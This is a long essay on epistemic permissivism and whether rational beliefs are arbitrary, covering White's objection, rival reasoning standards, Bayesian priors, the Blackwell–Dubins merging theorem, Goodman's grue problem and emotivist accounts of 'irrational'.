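Ye uses "arbitrarily" to mean "on irrelevant grounds", as in the Arbitrariness step. Nora can't say her belief is more rational than Felix's, since she has just learned that it isn't.

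White supported the objection with an example about pills, which Simpson adapts to credences. Suppose the evidence allows Nora a credence of either 0.2 or 0.6 that Jack is guilty. There are two pills, one for each credence, and she takes one that somebody picks at random. If she remembers how she came by her credence, she can hardly endorse it, even though the evidence allows it. But if permissivism is true, weighing the evidence seems no better than taking a pill, because it too leaves her with one permitted credence when she might as easily have ended up with the other. White found this consequence absurd and concluded that permissivism is false.

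Simpson illustrates the difficulty with a bet. Suppose Nora's credence that Jack is guilty is 0.6, and someone offers her a bet that pays back two dollars for every dollar staked if he is. Her own credence gives the bet an expected gain of 20 cents per dollar staked, while the credence of 0.2 that she considers equally rational gives it an expected loss of 60 cents. White would ask why she should act on the credence she has, as seems natural, when she could rationally have had the other.

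White's objection shows at most that people cannot rationally keep a belief once they recognise that their evidence also allows another attitude, not that evidence never allows two attitudes. But this is enough for the Arbitrariness step, which concerns people who know that their standards are no better than the alternatives. White makes the same inference as the arbitrariness argument, but in the opposite direction. He is convinced that beliefs based on a careful look at the evidence are not arbitrary, and infers that the evidence must allow only one attitude.

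One might object to the first premise that the evidence gives Nora a relevant reason for her belief. If the main witness turned out to have lied, she would think again, whereas a belief caused by a pill might not change. She lacks only a reason to believe Jack guilty rather than innocent. This difference is real, but White can answer that evidence is a poor reason for a belief if it would have been an equally good reason for the opposite belief. The permissivist needs to explain why the evidence favours guilt for Nora in particular.

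### From beliefs to standards

Many permissivists appeal to Nora's standard of reasoning. Perhaps she gives more weight to eyewitnesses and Felix gives more to physical traces. By her standard, the evidence supports only the belief that Jack is guilty, so she has not picked her belief at random from two open to her.

This also answers another of White's worries, that permissivism would let people ignore new evidence. Suppose Nora's credence in Jack's guilt is 0.6 and Felix's is 0.4, and both are rational. A new witness comes forward, and Felix's credence rises to 0.6. White asked why Nora shouldn't stay at 0.6, since that is evidently a rational credence given all the evidence, including the new testimony. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that Nora's standards, which supported 0.6 before the witness came forward, now support a higher credence. A credence of 0.6 is now rational only for people with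 standards like Felix's.

But if Felix's standard is as rational as Nora's, White and Richard Feldman will ask why she keeps hers. White's objection seems just as strong if we replace "belief" with "standard" throughout. Nora can now explain her beliefs, but she still can't explain why she reasons as she does.

Miriam Schoenfield answers that having a standard partly means thinking that following it is the best way to reach the truth. Nora can therefore consider Felix's standard rational and still think that hers is more likely to lead to true beliefs, which is a relevant reason to prefer it. As Simpson and Ye both report, Schoenfield admits that Nora is judging her standard by that same standard. Schoenfield thinks this is unavoidable, because we have no independent way to show that our standards are the best ones. If we needed one before we could rely on our standards, nobody could rationally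 believe much.

Ye argues that this reasoning is viciously circular. Nora's belief that her standard is the best guide to truth is rational only if the standard is still rational for her to hold. White asked whether it is still rational now that she knows about Felix's standard. Nora would be reasoning that her standard is still rational, so her high opinion of it is still rational, so she has a good reason to keep it, so it is still rational. This is worse than a rule-circular argument because the conclusion is one of the premises.

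Ye answers the threat of scepticism by saying that we are entitled to rely on our own standard, without a reason to prefer it, until we learn that a rival is equally good in some important respect. So Vera does not have to defend induction merely because Otto reasons differently. She would have to if she learned that counter-induction was also rational, but nothing about Otto gives her reason to think so. If Ye is right, the existence of rival standards does not by itself make anyone arbitrary, so the arbitrariness argument has to establish Parity first.

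Simpson has a different objection to Schoenfield's answer, which is that it is odd for Nora to judge Felix's standard less accurate than hers and then add that there is nothing wrong with using it. Following a suggestion of David Enoch's, Nora might say that hers is the best response to the evidence and that Felix's is good enough. Simpson replies that if Felix has missed something that makes a better response available, he has made a mistake we could blame him for. This seems too strict, since we don't usually blame people for falling slightly short of the best. But Enoch's suggestion does not help much with the Arbitrariness step, because that step is about cases in which no standard is better than its rivals, and here Nora's would be better than Felix's.

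It is also unclear what Nora and Felix should say to each other once they have gone through all the evidence. Wilson, in *Is Epistemic Permissivism a Consistent Position to Argue from?*, argues that a permissivist on a divided jury should not want to change the other jurors' minds, because she has no new evidence to offer them and does not think they are reasoning badly. He thinks permissivists should likewise stop trying to argue their opponents out of Uniqueness, since both sides of that debate also seem to be rational. I think this goes too far, because a person can be rational and mistaken, and Nora may want Felix to have a true belief as well as a rational one. But if he asks why he should adopt her standard, she will need to give him a reason other than that it is hers.

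Titelbaum and Kopec, who defend permissivism, concede that their view faces a difficulty, because a permissivist is supposed to respect other people's standards as equally rational while treating her own as the authority on what to believe. They think this tension may be the best motivation for Uniqueness.

### Standards that suit the reasoner

Simpson himself replies that different standards suit people with different abilities. In his example, the fictional detectives Veronica Mars and Nancy Drew have the same evidence about a crime with two suspects, X and Y. Mars is 70 per cent confident that X did it, while Drew is 70 per cent confident that Y did. Mars is very good at telling when a witness is insincere, so she weighs each statement separately. Drew is bad at this but good at fitting a mass of varied evidence into a single story, so she assesses the statements together. Each has an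 excellent record with her own method and would do worse with the other's.

Mars therefore has a reason relevant to truth for using her method, but that reason does not imply that Drew should use it too, just as glasses that help one person see clearly may not help another.

Ye objects that not everyone has such a reason. A detective with perfect abilities would be equally good with every rational method, so any choice between them would be arbitrary. It would be strange if only ordinary reasoners could avoid being arbitrary. Simpson admits that his reply is weaker when the detectives know a lot about each other. If Mars learns that Drew's record is as good as hers, she may have to move towards Drew's opinion. The reply works best when Mars has good evidence about her own abilities and knows only that someone with other abilities might rationally disagree.

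Mars and Drew also share the standard of using methods that have worked for them. Their own methods are not arbitrary because they meet this standard, much as with Anna's preference for station boards. Most of our disagreements are probably like this. But Vera can't use this reply against Otto, because he has a very poor record and takes it as support for his methods.

### Reliable standards that disagree

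White assumed that if two opposite beliefs are both rational, rational people have only an even chance of being right. Titelbaum and Kopec challenge this with an example they call the Reasoning Room. Ten people, each with a different way of reasoning, judge a series of hypotheses using the same evidence. For each hypothesis, nine reach the correct conclusion and one reaches the opposite. Nobody can predict who will be wrong, but in the long run each person is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

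If you are in the room, you can trust your reasoning because it is right nine times out of ten. A pill that gave you a belief at random would be right only half the time. You know that somebody in the room has reached the opposite conclusion by an equally good method, but that is no reason to give up your belief. It would not matter if someone had assigned the ten methods by lot, because all of them are good. Titelbaum and Kopec compare the room to climate forecasting groups that apply different techniques to roughly the same data. These groups may be about equally reliable even though their forecasts differ.

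A defender of Uniqueness can reply that the ten people do not have the same evidence, because each also knows what their own reasoning concluded. Titelbaum and Kopec think this reply has an awkward consequence. Suppose the original evidence supports the hypothesis and you wrongly conclude that it counts against it. Your mistake would then become part of your evidence and make your false conclusion rational. I find this less awkward than they do, because a person with a good record does learn something from her own verdicts, as she would from a reliable thermometer. But even if this reply is right, the example of the room still shows that knowing that an equally good method gives a different result need not make your belief arbitrary.

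Nora's jury differs from the room because it has split evenly. Jack is either guilty or not, so exactly half the jurors are wrong about him, however reliable they are in general. Walker (2022), in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, describes two highly reliable standards that agree 98 per cent of the time. In the other 2 per cent of cases, each is right half the time. A person who follows either standard will do very well overall. But if she learns that the two standards disagree about a case, her own is no more reliable there than a coin toss. Reliability thus gives her a good reason to have her standard, but not to keep a particular verdict after learning that an equally reliable standard contradicts it. Similarly, if you pick another person at random in the Reasoning Room and find that she disagrees with you, the chance that you are right drops from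 90 per cent to 50.

### Practical stakes

Some philosophers think that the stakes can determine what it is rational to believe. According to Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, we are justified in believing something only if it would be rational to act as if it were true. Suppose the evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that Jack is guilty. Someone who reads about the case over breakfast may be justified in believing that he did it, since little depends on her opinion. A juror with the same evidence should suspend judgement, because she might send an innocent man to prison. This result is permissive but not arbitrary, because the stakes vary in a regular way and explain why the juror needs stronger evidence than the reader.

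Appealing to stakes does not help Nora and Felix, who sit on the same jury and have the same stakes. Higher stakes can explain why one person believes that Jack is guilty while another suspends judgement, but not why another believes he is innocent, because they cannot turn evidence of guilt into evidence of innocence. The newspaper reader and the juror may also have the same credence, 0.8, and differ only about whether it is high enough for belief. If the rule about stakes applies to everyone, they are following a single standard.

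Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that we should judge beliefs just as we judge actions. If believing in Jack's innocence would make his sister much happier, and nothing else were affected, she ought to believe it. Rinard can also accept that we may sometimes settle a belief by tossing a coin, as we might choose a flavour of ice cream. On this view Nora has done nothing wrong, but only because it is not a fault to base a belief on something irrelevant to its truth. This gives anyone already worried that our standards might rest on comfort or habit more reason to worry.

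### Accepting the arbitrariness

Ye thinks that Nora's belief is arbitrary and that this is acceptable. She denies the second premise of White's objection, that it is always irrational to hold a belief one can keep only arbitrarily. We often accept arbitrary choices between actions. If you like steak and pizza equally well, you can order either without a reason to prefer it. Ye suggests that the same is true of two theories that explain the data equally well, one slightly simpler and the other slightly closer to the data. Picking a theory arbitrarily is normally a mistake because it means neglecting the evidence, but here you have already examined the evidence and it doesn't settle which theory to pick.

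Nobody can decide to believe that Jack is guilty the way they decide to order pizza. Blake Roeber has argued that if permissive cases are possible, healthy people can believe things at will, but Kieval, in *Permission to believe is not permission to believe at will*, denies that permissivism has this consequence. In any case, when Ye speaks of choosing a belief, she means forming it by deliberation. She asks whether a belief can be rational if someone ends up with it, rather than the alternative, for no good reason.

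Unlike steak and pizza, which can both satisfy you, the two verdicts about Jack can't both be true. A coin toss would give Nora only an even chance of a true belief. Ye replies that this counts against tossing the coin only if she could do better some other way, and the alternative is to suspend judgement. Suppose a true belief is worth 1, a false belief −1, and suspended judgement 0. Picking between guilt and innocence by chance then scores 0 on average, the same as suspending judgement. So Nora has no reason to think that suspending judgement serves the aim of truth any better.

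The result depends on how true and false beliefs are scored. If a false belief is worth −2, picking by chance scores −0.5 on average and suspending judgement is better. Ye answers that mistakes often have terrible practical consequences, as when a surgeon is wrong about where a tumour is, but that this does not make a false belief worse from the point of view of truth alone. Even if she is right, her own scoring gives a different result when there are more than two options. If three suspects are equally likely to have committed a murder and only one did, someone who picks one by chance will be right a third of the time and score −1/3 on average. Walker points out that philosophical disputes often have three or more sides, and argues that permissivism is much less plausible in those disputes.

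Ye takes another objection more seriously. Suppose I toss a coin today and come to believe that it will rain on Saturday. Since the toss gave me no evidence about the weather, I seem free to toss the coin again tomorrow, and could even plan now to believe the opposite by then. But if I want to have a true belief, and I believe that it will rain, it seems irrational to plan to believe that it won't. Ye compares planning to change a belief with deciding to have a child. People who care more about their careers than about family may know that parenthood will reverse their priorities, and they can still rationally decide to have a child, so we don't always have to plan from our present point of view. The comparison is ingenious but doesn't quite fit, because a new parent may be right to value different things, whereas changing my mind about Saturday's weather doesn't change the weather.

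I also doubt that Nora could go on believing in Jack's guilt in the way Ye describes. To believe something is to take it to be true. If Nora thinks her verdict is no more likely to be right than a coin toss, it would be more accurate for her to say that she doesn't know whether Jack did it. She could still vote either way, or defend a theory to see how far it goes, but these are actions rather than beliefs. So I think the premise Ye denies is true of belief in cases like Jack's, at least when the two sides are equally likely to be right. Nora should then suspend judgement about Jack, but it doesn't follow that all her beliefs are arbitrary. Most of them, such as her belief that Jack was in the courtroom, are supported by every standard she has reason to respect.

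### Being raised elsewhere

A similar worry arises when we learn how we acquired our standards. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford usually accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements, while those who had studied at Harvard usually rejected it. (An analytic statement, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is supposed to be true because of what its words mean.) Cohen had studied at Oxford, and he admitted that he would probably have rejected the distinction if he had studied at Harvard.

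White imagined a student in a similar position who has all the relevant evidence on some question but doesn't yet know what to make of it. She knows that MIT would teach her standards by which the answer is yes, and Berkeley standards by which it is no. If both sets of standards are rational, she could choose her university by the weather and rationally hold the resulting belief. White thought this absurd, and thought she would be no better off after graduating.

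Titelbaum and Kopec reply that this student knows something that other students may not. A student at MIT who has never heard of the Berkeley standards could be rational in answering yes, and one at Berkeley could be rational in answering no, even if someone who knows about both should suspend judgement. They add that luck determines our evidence as well as our standards, and that luck in our evidence doesn't usually trouble anyone. White himself once learned that Hume was born in 1711 by opening a book at random, and saw nothing wrong with believing it. He would say that whatever evidence we happen to come across usually leads to the truth. But Titelbaum and Kopec think we have just as much reason to say this about the standards people commonly use, since evolution and culture may have weeded out the unreliable ones.

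In their view, learning that you acquired your standard by chance should lower your confidence only if most of the standards you might have acquired are unreliable. This seems broadly right, and it explains why Anna need not worry about her flatmate. But it also matters how reliable those standards are on the question at hand. The student can see that the two universities would lead her to opposite answers, so one of them would mislead her on this question, however reliable it is on others. Cohen was in the same position, unless he could fault the Harvard arguments on grounds that did not just reflect his Oxford training.

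Schoenfield proposes a different test. Two religious friends, whom she calls Carmen and Joe, worried that they believed as they did only because of the people around them. She argues that discovering this may be a reason to become much less confident if the evidence allows only one rational response, but not if it allows both belief and disbelief. The first claim is plausible because, if there is only one right way to read the evidence and you read it as you do because of your school, you have some reason to suspect that you have misread it.

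The second part has the strange result that the less the evidence settles a question, the less Carmen would have to worry about where she grew up, because the evidence is more likely to allow opposite beliefs. But Schoenfield had originally asked her how she could be so sure she was right, and Carmen could be perfectly rational and still have no answer. If people raised elsewhere reason as well as she does and reach the opposite conclusion, she has some reason to be less sure, unless she can point to something that makes her more likely to be right than they are.

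## Arbitrary starting points in probability

If Carmen ought to be less sure of her religion, we can ask how sure she should have been before she looked at any evidence. Bayesian epistemology gives an exact rule for changing credences in response to evidence, but the rule does not determine which credences to start with. This makes it a good model of the Arbitrariness step, because we can separate the effect of the evidence on a belief from the credence the reasoner started with.

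### Priors and coherence

A reasoner's prior is the set of probabilities she assigns before the evidence in question comes in. Bayes' rule gives her probability for a hypothesis H once she has learned some evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a coin comes from a box in which each coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. You think the two kinds are equally likely, and the coin lands heads once. Your probability that it is a 60 per cent coin should rise from 0.5 to 0.6. If someone else started at 0.1, their probability should rise only to about 0.14. You both applied the same rule to the same evidence, so the difference between your final probabilities comes entirely from your priors.

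Bayesians also require coherence, which means obeying the axioms of probability. No probability may be negative, the probabilities of all the possibilities must sum to 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible things happens must be the sum of their separate probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the usual argument for coherence with a man who gives a claim a probability of 0.75 and its denial 0.30. He should therefore be willing to pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that wins $100 if it is false. If he buys both, he pays $105 and gets back $100 whatever happens. Bayesians call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Losing money is arguably a practical misfortune rather than a fault in one's beliefs, so some Bayesians argue instead that for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent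 one that is closer to the truth however things turn out.

Subjective Bayesians, such as Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, hold that priors need only be coherent. Critics complain that on this view anything goes. That is almost literally true of the choice of prior, but not of later judgements, because once a person has a prior, Bayes' rule determines how she should respond to any evidence she might receive.

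### Ann, Ben and Carl

Ann, Ben and Carl are watching a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, though none of them knows this. Before each toss they say how probable heads is, and each has a rule for working it out from the tosses so far.

| | Probability of heads on the next toss | Before any toss | After 7 heads in 10 | After 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
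| Ben | (heads + 1) / (tosses + 10) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Carl | (tails + 1) / (tosses + 2) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Carl is a counter-inductivist like Otto, but he doesn't need Otto's verbal defence of his method, because he has a coherent prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. We can check this for two tosses by multiplying his predictions. He gives two heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, two tails 1/6, heads then tails 1/3, and tails then heads 1/3, which sum to 1. Ann gives 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails and 1/6 to each mixed order, which also sum to 1. Ben's probabilities sum to 1 too, and the same is true for all three of them over any number of tosses.

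Nobody can therefore make a Dutch book against Carl, but he will still lose money. After a thousand tosses he will pay about 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on tails. Tails comes up three times in ten, so he will lose about 40 cents per bet on average. His losses depend on how this coin lands, whereas the man who accepted the Dutch book would have lost whatever happened.

Carl's predictions would be exactly right for some processes. One is drawing from an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball, where red stands for heads. Each time you draw a ball at random, you put it back and add a ball of the opposite colour. Ann's predictions fit an urn in which you add a ball of the same colour as the one you drew. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) notes that this second urn, known as Pólya's, produces the same pattern of results as a coin whose bias somebody picked at random,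 with every bias equally likely. Ann is reasoning as though the coin had a fixed bias that she doesn't know, while Carl is reasoning as though each result made the opposite result more likely on the next toss.

Ben's rule gives exactly the predictions that Ann would make if she had already seen eight tails in a row. They therefore disagree no more than two people who have seen slightly different evidence, and their disagreement fades as they see more tosses together. After n tosses, the gap between their predictions is less than 8/(n + 10), however the coin lands. But no run of tosses would make Ann predict as Carl does.

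### The merging theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result about when such disagreements fade. Suppose two people have coherent probabilities, P and Q, for everything that might happen in an endless series of observations. The theorem has one main condition, which mathematicians call absolute continuity: any event to which P gives probability zero must get probability zero from Q as well. If the condition holds, then with probability 1 according to Q,

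the largest difference, over all events A, between P(A given the first n observations) and Q(A given the first n observations)

shrinks to zero as n grows. The second person is then certain that the two will end up agreeing about everything still to come. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, show that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient.

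Ann and Ben meet the condition in both directions. Ann spreads her probability evenly over every possible bias, and Ben gives more to low biases but some to every range, so they give probability zero to the same events. In Carl's urn, by contrast, a colour that gets ahead tends to fall back, and *Almost sure convergence of Polya urn schemes* (2021) has a general theorem which implies that the share of each colour tends to one half. Carl is therefore certain, before the first toss, that the long-run frequency of heads will be exactly one half. Ann considers every long-run frequency between 0 and 1 equally likely, so she gives probability zero to its being exactly one half, as she does to any other exact value. Each therefore gives probability zero to something the other is certain of. But both give some probability to every finite run of heads and tails, so no tosses they see will strictly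 refute either of them.

Carl's stubbornness comes more from this zero than from counter-induction itself. Suppose Dora starts out almost like Carl, but allows one chance in a million that Ann's view of the coin is right. After ten tosses, her predictions are still nearly the same as Carl's. But Carl's prior gives 700 heads in a thousand tosses a probability of less than one in 10<sup>100</sup>, while Ann's gives it one in 1,001. This difference far outweighs Dora's initial doubts about Ann, and by the thousandth toss she too predicts heads with a probability of 0.70.

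We can't tell everyone to be like Dora and rule nothing out. There are uncountably many endless sequences of heads and tails, and Huttegger points out in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that a coherent person can give positive probability to at most countably many of them. So everyone has to give probability zero to some sequences that could happen, and coherence does not determine which ones.

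### Agreement in, agreement out

The theorem allows people to disagree about how probable things are, but requires them to agree about which things have probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality doesn't demand this agreement, because they see no principled way to decide whose zeros everyone should share. The condition is also a strange measure of how close two people's opinions are. Two people who give an event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 can still satisfy it, but if one says 0.000001 and the other zero, they may never agree.

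The philosopher of science John Earman suggested that a scientific community might be partly defined by what its members give probability zero, so that an account of scientific inference "must be relativized to a community". Nielsen and Stewart reply that if we define communities this way, the claim that scientists in a community meet the condition becomes empty. I think they are right, but a relativist would welcome Earman's suggestion because it implies that evidence brings people to agree only if they already belong to the same community.

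Even people who do meet the condition may have to wait a long time. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates two people who begin by giving heads probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89 and watch a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. After 600 tosses their predictions for the next toss are about one percentage point apart. But there are still claims about the longer future on which their probabilities differ by 23 points. (Strictly, the merging theorem does not cover this coin or Ann and Ben's, because all these people give probability zero to the exact bias it has. A separate result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, fills the gap.)

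In the short run, shared evidence can even move coherent people's probabilities further apart. Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts and an election with two candidates from each of two parties. Both experts learn who has won the primaries, and neither makes a mistake in responding to the news. The first expert considers the first party's winner the weakest of the four candidates, and lowers the probability that this party will win the election from 5/12 to 1/3. The second considers the same candidate the strongest, and raises the probability from 7/12 to 2/3.

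### Certain of success

According to a related theorem, under similar assumptions, a coherent person gives probability 1 to her beliefs converging to the truth on any question that the full, endless series of observations would settle. Bayesians often find this reassuring, but Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, thinks it should embarrass them ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

Belot imagines that you are shown an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and have to judge whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block of digits for ever. No finite stretch can settle this, since any stretch could continue either way. Suppose you are open-minded, in the sense that whatever you have seen so far, some further digits would make you think it at least 50 per cent likely that the sequence is periodic, and others would make you think it less likely than that. Then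 an adversary can keep you changing your mind for ever by showing you digits that fit a repeating pattern until you favour "periodic", breaking the pattern until you favour the opposite, and starting again. Belot proves that, in a standard topological sense of "typical", an open-minded person fails in this way on typical sequences. But coherence requires you to give probability zero to being shown a sequence on which you fail, so you cannot think your method is good and still allow a real chance that it will fail.

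Huttegger replies that nobody can be open-minded about every question, so we should not assume that open-mindedness about this one is a virtue. He adds that a set can be topologically large and still deserve probability zero. He also points out that nobody ever observes an endless sequence, and he treats such sequences only as a convenient approximation of very long finite ones. These points considerably weaken Belot's example. But anyone who dismisses endless failure because nobody can observe it should also give no weight to the promise of eventual agreement, for the same reason.

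*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski et al., 2018) argues that Belot's topological conditions defeat themselves, because they force people into extreme opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies. The paper proposes instead to call people modest if new facts can resolve their disputes. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2019) argues that this reply attributes stronger conditions to Belot than he accepts.

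Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, suggests another solution. The theorems normally assume countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinitely many incompatible possibilities. De Finetti, among others, did not think rationality requires it, and Elga shows that Bayesians who drop it are free to doubt that they will reach the truth. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the modest opinions Elga recommends can lead a person to become certain of something false. Pomatto and colleagues also show that without countable additivity, two people who meet the merging condition may disagree for ever. Mathematicians are still working out how much of the theorems still holds without it. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, refute a purported 2021 theorem on exactly when one strong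 form of convergence to the truth still holds.

Whoever is right about modesty, Carl's case shows that the convergence theorem can do little to answer the charge of arbitrariness. The theorem describes what coherent people expect of their own opinions, and they all expect them to converge to the truth. Carl is certain that his will, but he is also certain that the frequency of heads will settle at one half, and on this coin it won't.

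### Narrowing the choice of priors

Many Bayesians therefore want to add demands. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) separates radical subjective Bayesians, who ask only for coherence, from moderate ones, who also accept the Principal Principle. Roughly, this principle requires that if you know the objective chance of an event, and nothing else relevant, your probability for the event should equal that chance. Carl can still follow this sensible rule just by believing that the coin's chance of landing heads changes from toss to toss in the way his formula describes.

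We could exclude Carl by requiring people to ignore the order in which results come. Ann gives heads-heads-tails and heads-tails-heads the same probability, 1/12, whereas Carl gives them 1/8 and 1/6. De Finetti proved that anyone who ignores order in an endless series reasons as if there were a fixed but unknown bias, and seeing heads never makes such a person less confident of heads. But this can't be a rule for every subject, because someone who thinks that rainy days come in spells is right to care about their order.

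Objective Bayesians add the principle of indifference, under which you give two possibilities the same probability if you have no more reason to expect one than the other. If you know only that a die is symmetrical, each face gets a probability of 1/6. But we can usually divide up the possibilities in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a square with sides between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If you are indifferent about the length, the probability that the sides are shorter than 2 centimetres is 1/3. If you are indifferent about the area, which lies between 1 and 16 square centimetres, it is 1/5. A method due to Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes, meant to make the answer independent of units and scale, gives 1/2.

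A similar problem arises when you toss a coin twice. You might be indifferent between no heads, one head and two heads, and give each a probability of 1/3, which is Ann's prior. Or you might be indifferent between the four possible sequences and give each 1/4. In that case the first toss gives you no evidence about the second, and if you treat longer series the same way, you will still give heads a probability of 0.50 after 700 heads in a thousand tosses. Whether you learn from experience therefore depends on which possibilities you are indifferent between. Roger White has replied that the principle is not at fault, because we must be mistaken in at least one of these cases when we judge that we have no more reason to expect one possibility than another. He may be right, but we then need a standard for making those judgements, and people might disagree about that too.

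Another proposal is to give simpler hypotheses a higher prior. Ray Solomonoff made this precise in the 1960s, using the length of the computer programs that generate a sequence to measure its simplicity. A program's length depends on the programming language, but the difference between any two general-purpose languages has a fixed limit, so it matters less as the data grow.

### Grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that what we predict from the same evidence can depend on the words we use to describe it. He called a thing "grue" if someone has examined it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody has examined it by then and it is blue. Suppose the cutoff is midnight tonight. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The rule "expect more of the same" therefore supports two conflicting predictions about an emerald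 first examined tomorrow. We expect it to be green if we describe the earlier emeralds as green, but blue if we describe them as grue, because a grue thing not examined before the cutoff is blue.

We can do the same to Ann. Call a toss "hails" if it is one of the first thousand and lands heads, or if it comes later and lands tails. Greta uses Ann's formula, but counts hails instead of heads. For the first thousand tosses, she and Ann make identical predictions. If 700 of those tosses land heads, they are also 700 hails, so Greta gives hails a probability of 0.70 on the next toss. But on toss 1,001 hails means tails, so she gives heads 0.30, which is Carl's prediction, even though she used Ann's rule.

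Unlike Carl, Greta meets the condition of the merging theorem. If the coin carries on as before, her probability will be about 0.50 after another thousand tosses, and she will eventually agree with Ann. But their eventual agreement is little help on toss 1,001, and we could have set the change at a million tosses instead. However much evidence Ann has, some coherent prior fits it just as well and would eventually merge with hers, but gives a very different probability for the next toss.

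Goodman argues that whether "hails" seems like an artificial word with a number built into it depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "hails" would explain "heads" as hails for the first thousand tosses and the opposite afterwards, which sounds just as artificial. But Ann can see that a coin has landed heads without knowing how many tosses came before, while Greta has to keep count to recognise hails. I think this is a good reason to prefer Ann's vocabulary, but it doesn't come from coherence, and Greta might ask why being easy for us to recognise should make a property a better basis for prediction. Goodman thought we should trust the predicates that people have used most in past predictions, which would make the right prediction about emeralds depend on the history of our language.

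Coherence and Bayes' rule together still prevent people from choosing after each toss what it should mean, and they make the difference between Ann and Ben unimportant in the end. But suppose Ben began at 0.10 because he had already watched this coin land tails eight times, while his brother, who had seen no tosses, began at 0.10 because he dislikes the face on the heads side. Both are coherent, and they will make the same predictions at every toss. Only the brother's starting point is arbitrary, and to criticise him for it we need a standard that covers his reasons as well as his probabilities.

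## Is calling someone irrational only stating a preference?

Ann could tell Ben's brother that it is irrational to distrust a coin because of the face on it. According to the Preference step, she would only be voicing a dislike. But even if she has no absolute standard to appeal to, that doesn't settle what she is doing when she calls him irrational, and philosophers who reject absolute standards give very different answers.

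### Emotivism

The bluntest answer extends emotivism, a theory about moral judgements, to judgements of rationality. Emotivism holds that moral judgements express feelings and are neither true nor false. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that if you tell someone "you acted wrongly in stealing that money", the only fact you state is that they stole it. The word "wrongly" just adds a tone of horror. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaepistemology* (2022) compares disputes over whether there are objective epistemic facts to the dispute over moral facts, so it is natural to try emotivism on "irrational" too. When Vera calls Otto irrational for fearing the next loaf, she would then mean something like "Otto fears the next loaf: boo!"

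Ayer distinguished expressing a feeling from reporting one. If Vera were reporting that she dislikes Otto's way of thinking, her remark would be true as long as she was sincere, and Otto could agree with it. If she is only expressing her dislike, as a boo does, her remark isn't true or false, so Otto can't contradict it. Ayer accepted the consequence that people never really argue about values. He thought they argue about facts, hoping the other person will react to the facts as they do, and resort to abuse if this fails.

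Even Ayer, the best-known emotivist, did not treat the word "rational" this way, so he did not take the Preference step. In the same book he defined a rational belief as one we reach by the methods we now consider reliable. He said that there is no absolute standard of rationality and that new methods might one day make our present beliefs irrational, but he did not think this made them any less rational now.

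The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson tried to account for disagreement. A couple planning an evening out may agree about every fact and still disagree in attitude, because one wants to go to the cinema, the other wants to go to a concert, and each wants to change the other's mind. Stevenson suggested that "this is good" means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well". On a similar account of "irrational", Vera would be showing her disapproval and trying to change how Otto thinks.

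This gives Vera and Otto a real conflict, but it makes reasons hard to distinguish from pressure. Stevenson held that any factual statement can serve as a reason for a moral judgement if the speaker thinks it likely to change someone's attitude. If Otto is vain, telling him that counter-induction has gone out of fashion may work better than pointing out that bread has been harmless for thirty years. Vera can say that fashion is a bad reason, but on this account she would only be expressing another attitude.

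### Garfinkel's challenge

In *Realism and Rationality*, Ben Garfinkel (2019) argues that without facts about what we should believe or do, we can still describe the world and tell each other which beliefs we like, "and that seems to be about it". He was writing for the "rationalist community", a loose, mostly online group interested in reasoning better, many of whom deny that there are such facts. Yet many of them also say that we ought to update our beliefs by Bayes' rule. Garfinkel doubts that they mean only "hurrah for Bayes' rule", because they seem to regard other ways of updating as incorrect, not just different.

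Garfinkel's main example is decision theory, the study of how to choose when we are uncertain. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected you to take only that one, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Some philosophers say you should take only the closed box, since people who do so usually end up with a million. Others say you should take both, since that gets you an extra thousand whatever is in the closed box. But both sides accept both of these facts about the money. If there is no further fact about what you should do, Garfinkel can't see what they are disagreeing about. He compares people who deny such facts but join the debate to an atheist who eagerly follows arguments about which god is the true one.

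He also points out that some people make the opposite mistake of rejecting every "should" and then concluding that we should just do what we want. As Garfinkel says, they might as well conclude that we should "just open up souvenir shops". The arbitrariness argument can lead people into the same mistake. If no standard is absolute, it doesn't follow that we are entitled to believe whatever we like, because "believe whatever you like" is also a standard and is no more absolute than the others.

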